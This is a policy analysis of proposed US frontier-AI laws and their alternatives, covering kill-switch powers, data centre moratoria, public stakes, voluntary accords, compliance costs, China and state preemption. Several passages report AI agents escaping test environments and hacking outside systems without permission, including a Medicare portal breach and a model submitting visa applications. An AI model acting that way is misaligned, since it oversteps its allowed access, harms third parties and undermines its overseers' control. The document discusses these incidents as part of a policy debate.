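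CAISI could also require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues concluded that this would in effect let CAISI ban AI research done entirely by AI systems. The concern is that if each model improves its successor, AI could progress faster than people can check it. Altman's 2015 list had asked for a person to approve each round of self-improvement. But approval may mean little if a researcher has ten minutes to review a thousand experiments, so "meaningful" would need a definition that an evaluator could test.

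The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This should cover an agent that escapes from a test and attacks a hospital. It is unclear whether the AI LEAD Act would cover that case.

Most of the draft would not apply until 18 months after it became law, which would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards. But AI can advance a lot in 18 months. In June 2025, eighteen months before the draft appeared, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, and by July 2026 its models were hacking other companies unprompted. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary would often depend on the developer, the press or a victim to learn of an emergency.

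### A moratorium on data centres

In December 2025, Bernie Sanders called for a halt to data centre construction. In early 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed national safeguards. The sponsors wanted those safeguards to cover the safety of AI products, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centres on electricity bills and the environment.

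This approach is appealing because officials would not have to decide which models are dangerous. A large data centre covers many acres and draws as much power as a city, so nobody can build one secretly. The bill would also change the industry's incentives, because companies that now gain from delay in Congress would need Congress to act before they could expand.

A halt to construction would slow AI but not stop it, because companies could keep training models on the computers they already had, and better methods would keep raising what those computers could do. If computing power and efficiency each tripled every year, their combined effect would grow ninefold a year. Without new computers it would still triple, so a year's progress at the old rate would take two years. The delay might be longer, because researchers need computing power to discover better methods, or shorter if companies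 rented new data centres abroad.

The moratorium could also strengthen the companies that Sanders most wants to restrain. Firms that already owned large data centres would keep them, and a new competitor could not build its own. If Congress failed to agree on safeguards, the moratorium could last for decades, which some of its supporters would welcome. In 1976 California banned new nuclear reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Nearly fifty years later the government had not done so and the ban was still in force.

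### Public stakes and the nuclear precedent

Proposals for public ownership have come from people who agree on little else. In March 2021 Altman published an essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, which proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay a similar tax in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment from the fund. If the public kept all the shares from a company, it would own about 22% of it after ten years:

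*1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 0.22*.

Sanders has proposed giving ownership to workers as well as to the public. His plan for the 2020 presidential campaign would have made large companies of every kind transfer at least 2% of their shares to employees each year until employees owned 20%. It would also have let employees elect 45% of the board. In 2022 he wanted semiconductor companies that took federal subsidies to give the government shares or similar rights in return. Congress passed the subsidies without that condition.

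Others have wanted government control for national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the government would take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with makers of military aircraft. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It wanted the government to fund leading AI companies through long-term contracts, which would have left the companies in private hands.

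None of these proposals would have nationalised an AI developer. The bipartisan CREATE AI Act of 2023 proposed a much milder form of public ownership. It would have given researchers access to shared computing power and data, so that universities could study advanced AI without depending on the companies.

The executive branch has meanwhile taken stakes in private companies. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which the government had already promised the company as grants. Sanders welcomed the deal. The stake could make money for taxpayers, but it gave the government little say over what Intel does, because the government agreed to take no seat on the board. The government got more control from a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which Nippon Steel gave it in June 2025 to win approval for its takeover. That share lets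 the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI company could let it veto the release of a model.

The main American precedent for full public ownership is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. A new civilian commission took over the work from the Army in January 1947. Private firms ran many of the government's plants as contractors.

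AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that weaken the comparison. By 1946 the government had spent about $2 billion on the bomb and built the plants itself, so it had few private owners to displace, whereas private investors have paid for most of frontier AI. Plutonium is also hard to make and hide, while a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few disks.

In 1954, eight years after the act, Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence, largely because it wanted their money and skill for civilian power. The Atomic Energy Commission then had to both promote nuclear energy and regulate its safety. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it into separate agencies. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have the same conflict of interest, since every delay to a profitable model would reduce the value of its shares.

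### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so taking a bare majority would have cost more than $250 billion even then. The government could avoid much of that expense by collecting shares as a tax, as Altman suggested, or in return for subsidies, as it did with Intel. Opponents would probably challenge a tax on a company's whole value as a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

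A shutdown order raises a different question, because the company keeps its model and loses only the use of it. The Supreme Court has often let the government impose such losses without payment. In 1928 it upheld a Virginia law under which the state had cut down healthy-looking cedar trees that carried a disease killing nearby apple orchards. In 1958 it refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free miners and equipment for more urgent work.

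These rulings suggest that the government would not owe compensation for briefly halting a dangerous model. That is less certain for a long halt based on a mistake. The Kill Switch Act has no clause on compensation, so a company that thought an order amounted to a taking would have to sue. Congress could promise to compensate companies when an order turns out to be baseless, but officials might then hesitate in a real emergency.

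### A president's control of the switch

The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security at will, and might use the power against a company for political reasons. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic shows that this risk is real. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Defense Department also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March.

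The text of the Kill Switch Act gives opponents some grounds for concern. The Secretary could order a company to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's own terms of service. An official could try to use this power against a journalist or a campaign group. However, an order would require a covered incident and have to be proportionate to it, and the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress. But the information companies submit would be exempt from public records laws, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether an order was justified.

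Supporters can reply that presidents already act against AI companies with laws written for other purposes. The export controls of June 2026 illustrate the need for the "clear authority and process" that Lieu asked for when he introduced the bill. The government aimed the controls only at foreigners, but they took two models away from every user. A law written for AI can at least specify what evidence an official needs and which court hears the appeal.

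Congress could reduce the risk further by making each order expire after two weeks unless a judge renewed it, or by giving the power to an independent commission. Courts have also stopped presidents who acted without a statute. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A statute that granted such authority over AI companies would remove that protection, so Congress would need to draft its limits carefully.

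A president might also decline to use the power. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" order a shutdown, so a company on good terms with the White House could keep running a model that officials had the power to stop.

### Private investment

Investors will pay less for a company that the government can close or partly take over. Suppose a data centre would earn $10 billion over its life and cost $9 billion to build. If investors think there is a 15% chance that a government order will make it worthless, its expected earnings fall to $8.5 billion and they will not build it. This example exaggerates the effect of a temporary halt to one model, because the data centre could run other models meanwhile. The example is closer to what investors would fear from nationalisation.

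Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, argued that the bill would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, predicting that customers in sensitive fields would buy more from developers that can shut their systems down. This is plausible for the requirement that developers have that ability, because a bank or a power company has good reason to prefer a model that its maker can control. It is less convincing for the government's power to order a shutdown, because customers that depend on a model would also have to plan for losing it.

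People who want to slow AI down intend some loss of investment, but useful projects lose funding along with dangerous ones. How much they lose depends on the policy. A limit on the growth of frontier capabilities would still let a company sell existing models for medical research, whereas a ban on new data centres would restrict both frontier development and medical uses. The choice of policy also affected investment in nuclear power. When the government owned every reactor, there was almost no private investment. After Congress replaced public ownership with licences in 1954, utilities began to finance their own plants, under a regulator that could still order them to shut down.

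## The case against new federal rules

Opponents of new federal rules argue that current law covers most of the harm AI can do, and that a mistaken statute would be hard to undo. They would rely on the courts, existing agencies and promises from the companies. President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson both took this position in the autumn of 2026.

### Existing law and the value of waiting

In comments to the White House science office, the International Center for Law and Economics argued that laws against deception, discrimination and unsafe products apply whether a person or an algorithm causes the harm. Federal agencies have used those laws against companies that use AI, without needing a new statute. In 2023, a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a claim that its hiring software automatically rejected older applicants. The same year, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from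 using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

Both cases involved businesses that used software on the public. Existing law fits an escaped AI agent less well. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A developer whose model broke into a computer unprompted can argue that the developer did not intend the break-in. The victim could still sue for negligence, but would first have to find out whose model it was.

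Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long defended what he calls "permissionless innovation". In his 2014 book of that name he wrote that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default", leaving society to deal with problems as they appear. His model is American internet policy in the 1990s. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, the Clinton administration announced in 1997 that "the private sector should lead" in electronic commerce, and American companies went on to dominate the industry.

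Thierer contrasts this with the telephone network. ICLE cites his finding that detailed mandates delayed digital networks and mobile phones in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers at Bell Labs described a cellular system in 1947, but the first commercial service in the United States didn't open until 1983, partly because regulators were slow to assign radio frequencies.

The internet's history is weaker evidence than the telephone's, because the United States also had a huge single market, plentiful venture capital and the universities that had helped build the network. Nobody can say how much of the internet's success was due to light rules. The country could also learn by trial and error without much wider harm, because a failed website in 1998 mostly hurt its investors.

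ICLE also makes an economic argument for waiting: a rule imposes costs that nobody can recover, while waiting leaves Congress free to write a better rule once it knows more. Suppose a rule would waste $3 billion if AI turned out to be safe, but prevent $20 billion of harm over the next year if AI turned out to be dangerous. Waiting a year is the better choice if the chance of danger is below 3 ÷ 23, or about 13%. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, the chance would have to be below 0.3% for waiting to be better. People who disagree about waiting therefore often disagree about how bad the worst case is.

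Waiting also helps only if someone collects evidence in the meantime. ICLE accepts this and calls its policy active information-gathering. Its precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which stopped the FAA from writing most safety rules for passenger spacecraft until companies had more experience, unless a serious accident happened first. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing. ICLE credits the law with enabling a commercial space industry that includes reusable rockets.

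That precedent can also support regulation. The 2004 act relaxed the rules only for passengers, who had agreed to the risk. Spacecraft operators still needed a launch licence to protect people on the ground, and the FAA now caps the expected number of public casualties at one per 10,000 launches. If an escaped AI agent attacks a company's computers, that company is like the people on the ground, because it never agreed to the risk.

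ICLE also argues that new duties favour large companies, because the cost of lawyers and documentation is largely fixed. Compliance costs of $2 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.015% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The argument is strong against a law that covers every company, but weaker against the FRONTIER Act, whose thresholds would exempt the $10 million company unless it had trained a frontier model.

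### Johnson, Trump and the fear of losing to China

Republican leaders emphasized China more than legal costs. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote in spring 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

The leadership did not change its position in response to the industry's own warnings that September. Johnson said on 15 September that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He thought fears of human extinction were overstated, and warned that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China". Trump, who had called the issue a "hoax", posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already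 had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

Johnson's objection applies to Sanders's proposed halt to data centres but not to the FRONTIER Act, which would let companies keep developing and releasing models. Trump's second point is partly true, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026, though officials had to improvise with a law written for other purposes.

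Some Republicans took a middle position. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" and wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then put into law.

### The SANDBOX Act

On 10 September 2025, Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* in the U.S. Senate, turning the light-touch argument into a bill. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product under supervision without obeying all the usual rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's release *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents the bill as the first step in a five-part framework. In it, Cruz said that if China wins, the world risks "an order built on surveillance and coercion".

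Under the bill, a company that builds or uses AI could get relief from federal agency rules as follows.

1. The company applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It names the rules it wants waived and explains why the benefits outweigh the risks.
2. Within 14 days, OSTP sends the application to each agency responsible for one of those rules. The agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it does not object.
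3. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to uphold the refusal or overrule it.
4. The company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks. The waiver lasts two years, and OSTP can renew it four times, for ten years in all.

General Motors (GM) experienced the kind of delay Cruz wants to end. In January 2018 it asked the road safety agency to exempt a self-driving car from standards written for human drivers. According to ICLE, the agency took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and GM withdrew the request in 2020 without a final answer. Under the SANDBOX Act, OSTP could have proceeded after 104 days, or 134 with an extension, if the agency had not responded.

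As safeguards, the bill would require a company to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and tell consumers about the waiver, and it would preserve consumers' existing rights to sue. But it defines a health and safety risk as one that is "likely" to cause injury or death, which might not cover a 1% chance of killing a thousand people, the kind of risk that worries supporters of regulation. A White House policy office would also make the final decision, and its director could propose waivers himself. The director, Michael Kratsios, testified in favour of sandboxes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.

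The SANDBOX Act would change little for frontier developers at first, because no federal rule tells them how to train or test a model. It could matter a great deal if Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act. The minimum safety requirements the Commerce Department would write under that act appear to fit the SANDBOX Act's definition of a rule, so a developer could ask OSTP to waive them. Duties written into the FRONTIER Act itself would still apply. The SANDBOX Act went to the committee Cruz chairs, and LegisLetter's *SANDBOX Act* records no floor debate.

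### Promises to the White House

The main alternative to new rules is a set of promises from companies to the President. The Biden administration obtained the first set in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises, including testing systems before release with some help from independent experts, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, letting outsiders report flaws, and publishing what the systems could and could not do.

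Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Biden's officials called the promises a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and said they would also pursue bipartisan legislation.

The Trump administration has relied more heavily on voluntary action. Its June 2026 order invited companies to give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave officials no power to approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted.

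On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, are not on the list.

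The Accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. This is a sensible structure, and banks use a similar one. It also resembles part of the FRONTIER Act, but with an important difference: under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board and not to a regulator.

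The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the Accord had achieved. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished. According to the Accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out those deadlines.

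| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What the commitment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | What the controls must achieve |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
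| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | Whether the meeting takes place by then |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, so a company that missed all of these deadlines would owe no fine under it. Other laws might apply in some cases. The FTC can sue a company whose public promises deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue if false statements mislead them. Either would have to show that the promise mattered to people's decisions, which would be difficult if the company had merely hired its auditor late.

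In practice, the administration's leverage is political. In October its task force learned that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told companies to report and fix such behaviour at once, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company that wants federal contracts or export permits has good reason to take such a warning seriously, but less if it expects the president to side with it or if the next president loses interest.

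### What compliance would cost

Few estimates exist of what rules on frontier developers would cost, and the direct costs they give are small. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined the quarterly reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The official estimate was 333 hours of work in the first year. The author also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. The article concludes that official figures are systematically too low, but for this rule one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was only 14% above it. A chatbot's guess is also weak evidence, and a copy of the article posted as *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* says that compliance estimates are "notoriously unreliable".

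Even the highest figure, 1,140 hours, is trivial for the companies concerned. At $150 an hour, it comes to $171,000. The computing power alone for a training run that reaches 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, roughly 800 times as much.

An audit law would cost more than a reporting rule. If the FRONTIER Act's duties required 20 extra employees at $300,000 each and a $2 million audit, they would cost a company $8 million a year. That would be 2.4% of annual AI spending for a company that barely met the bill's test of $1 billion in spending over three years, and 0.06% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The burden would fall more heavily on the smaller company, as ICLE predicts, but 2.4% seems unlikely to decide who competes at the frontier.

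Critics often cite higher figures from Europe. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. The 17% figure comes from a 2021 study of high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and assumes a company with no existing quality controls. It is a poor guide to costs for a frontier developer with a large safety staff.

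None of these estimates includes the cost of delay, which could be much larger. A company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue earns about $250 million a week, so delaying an important model by a month could cost it more than decades of paperwork. Opponents therefore have a reason to resist licensing more strongly than disclosure, as Altman did in 2025.

The best evidence on how regulation affects investment comes from the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. That November, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European and American technology start-ups before and after the law took effect. They estimated that weekly venture capital deals in Europe fell by about 18% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal by about 40%. In 2022, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the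 law had driven about a third of apps out of Google's app store, and that the arrival of new apps had fallen by half.

A third study tested the claim that rules favour big companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which increased the shares of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

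These studies are good evidence that a broad technology law can reduce investment and help incumbents, at least for a while. The first study covers only a few months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. None of the three measured the law's benefits, and some of the apps that disappeared may have been misusing personal data. More importantly, the GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' data, even a shop with a mailing list, so it is a much better guide to the AI LEAD Act, which has no size threshold, than to a bill that covers a few companies with billions of dollars.

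California's transparency law, in force since January 2026, is the only American test so far of rules for frontier developers. It has not visibly deterred investors. Basu noted that by late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors might have offered even more without the law, but these figures make it hard to argue that published safety plans drive capital away.

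### The race with China

American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones, but only by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The two estimates use different methods, so they do not prove that the gap has narrowed. The gap also depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in hacking ability.

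Johnson's side has a fair point that delays matter with a lead of three months. If officials held every new American model for 30 days before release, they would use up a third of that lead. But the loss would not grow with each model, provided that companies could keep developing the next one during the review. The delay would also affect only what the public can buy, so American companies would still have their stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers who train on the answers of American models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in 2025, would have to wait too.

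An annual audit or an incident report does not have to delay a release. Access to advanced chips probably matters far more to the race with China, and the administration has been willing to loosen export limits on them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for the government receiving 25% of the revenue.

China also regulates its own AI companies, and its laws are much stricter than the non-binding principles that the United States persuaded every G20 member, including China, to endorse in 2026. Those principles favour light regulation and no new agencies. Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer the public a chatbot able to influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator, which had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a 2024 technical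 standard, they are to test with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden ones. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier while needing approval before release, under a rule close to the one Altman called "disastrous" for the United States. This is the best available evidence that such a requirement does not by itself ruin a country's chances of competing in AI. The evidence is limited, because Chinese officials want the industry to succeed and may approve its products quickly, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the rules. The rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they barely restrict what it trains.

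The Chinese system mainly tests whether a model says something the Communist Party forbids, and offers less protection against the catastrophes that American bills address. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and that none had done so. Opponents of regulation can reasonably say that American safety rules would have no Chinese equivalent, although China does regulate its developers.

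### Whether companies keep their promises

Western companies did not do much better at keeping the promises made in Seoul. Five of the 17 other signatories had not published a framework either. The published frameworks were often too vague to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. More seriously, they found that an outsider often could not tell from a framework whether the company had kept its commitments.

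In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues audited the 2023 promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company ran a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 on each of the 16 signatories. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

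Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 Accord. Theft of weights is among the dangers that most worry national security officials, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against spies. Some signatories also had few secret weights to protect, because they mostly used other companies' models or published their own. A company could also score well for things it was already doing, so the audit cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Still, 17 months after the first promises, the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had said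 they would do.

The researchers recommended precise commitments and a public report on how each company had met them. The 2026 Accord's deadlines are more precise than the 2023 text, but none of them is for a public report.

In 2026, AI agents began attacking real computers, which tested how AI companies behave in practice. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had gone beyond their tests. All three companies had promised in 2023 to test their systems for security before release, and most of these incidents happened during testing. The companies could therefore say that they were keeping the promise, which did not require them to keep the tests contained.

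The companies disclosed incidents more slowly than the bills before Congress would require. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of which Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) dated to May or June. The public learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself.

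These delays are not directly comparable with the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period, which would start only when a company had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. Some of the delay in 2026 may have been the time it took to notice. The report would also have gone to the Commerce Department, which would then have had to decide whether to warn Australia.

One state, California, already required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its law covered a loss of control only if someone died or was injured. It did not cover an agent that stole data without hurting anyone, so companies were still largely free to choose when to disclose such incidents.

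Defenders of self-regulation can reply that the companies did disclose incidents without a federal law to compel them, in some cases in detail and despite the harm to their reputations. Outsiders cannot count the incidents a company kept quiet, so judging companies by the number they disclose would make the most open ones look the worst. But this also weakens the case for relying on promises, because nobody outside the companies can verify that they disclosed everything. On the day of the Accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu noted. Under the Accord, such warnings should reach an independent committee of the board, but the company would still decide whether anyone else hears them.

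## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place safety duties on frontier developers, which Congress has never done. People who agree on the rest of a federal law can still disagree about whether it should override these state laws. Bullock admired the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act but opposed the draft because of its effect on state laws. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

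The dispute is largely about which legislature to trust. Even people who want the same rule, such as annual audits, can disagree. Some may expect Congress to pass a single AI law and then neglect it for twenty years, so they want states to be free to improve on it. Others may think that only the federal government can hire enough experts to judge an audit, and that Republicans will accept audits only in return for overriding state laws. Republicans are also split, since Cruz wants to stop states from holding back the industry, while Hawley and many Republican governors do not want Congress to overrule state legislatures.

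Congress can choose among three designs.

- *A ban on state rules.* States may not regulate AI, or some part of it, and Congress puts no federal rule in place of theirs.
- *A single standard.* Congress writes a federal rule, and states may not add to it. Critics call this a ceiling.
- *A floor.* Congress sets a minimum, and states may demand more.

Suppose one state gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and another gives them 24 hours. If Congress banned state AI laws, companies would not have to report to either state. If Congress made 72 hours the single standard, that deadline would apply everywhere. If it made 72 hours a minimum standard that states could tighten, companies in the first state would have to report within 72 hours, but the second state could keep its 24-hour deadline.

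A company that sells its models nationwide would probably work to the shortest deadline anyway, so a federal floor would relieve it of very little. The floor would displace only weaker rules that the company already satisfies. People in states with no law of their own would gain most from it.

### The state laws

California's legislature passed the strictest of these measures, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Eight California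 Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, including Scott Peters, who later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, leaving mostly disclosure rules.

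New York and Illinois followed California with similar laws. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the three laws and found that they define frontier models and catastrophic risk similarly but differ in deadlines, fines and audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the date New York's law takes effect and the fine for a first violation. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

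| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, limit on risky releases | 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework, report on each new model, whistleblower protection | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
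| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published framework, report on each new model, filings on ownership | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | As in New York, with whistleblower protection and yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |

All three enacted laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties apply to the same few companies.

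### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered state laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to use. The bill set no federal safety rule in their place.

The budget bill appealed to the moratorium's supporters because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. Such bills may contain only measures that affect spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise five-year moratorium with exemptions for child safety and for artists' control of their voices and likenesses. She abandoned it when critics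 argued that the exemptions were too weak.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. That October, Roll Call reported that he was still interested in a moratorium but had announced no plan to pass one.

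House leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence authorization act. President Trump publicly supported the idea. The attempt failed after broad opposition from both parties, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the act passed in December without the provision.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the order's main reasons were that a patchwork of state laws could burden companies, interfere with interstate commerce and slow innovation. The order required the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after they had paid for building networks.

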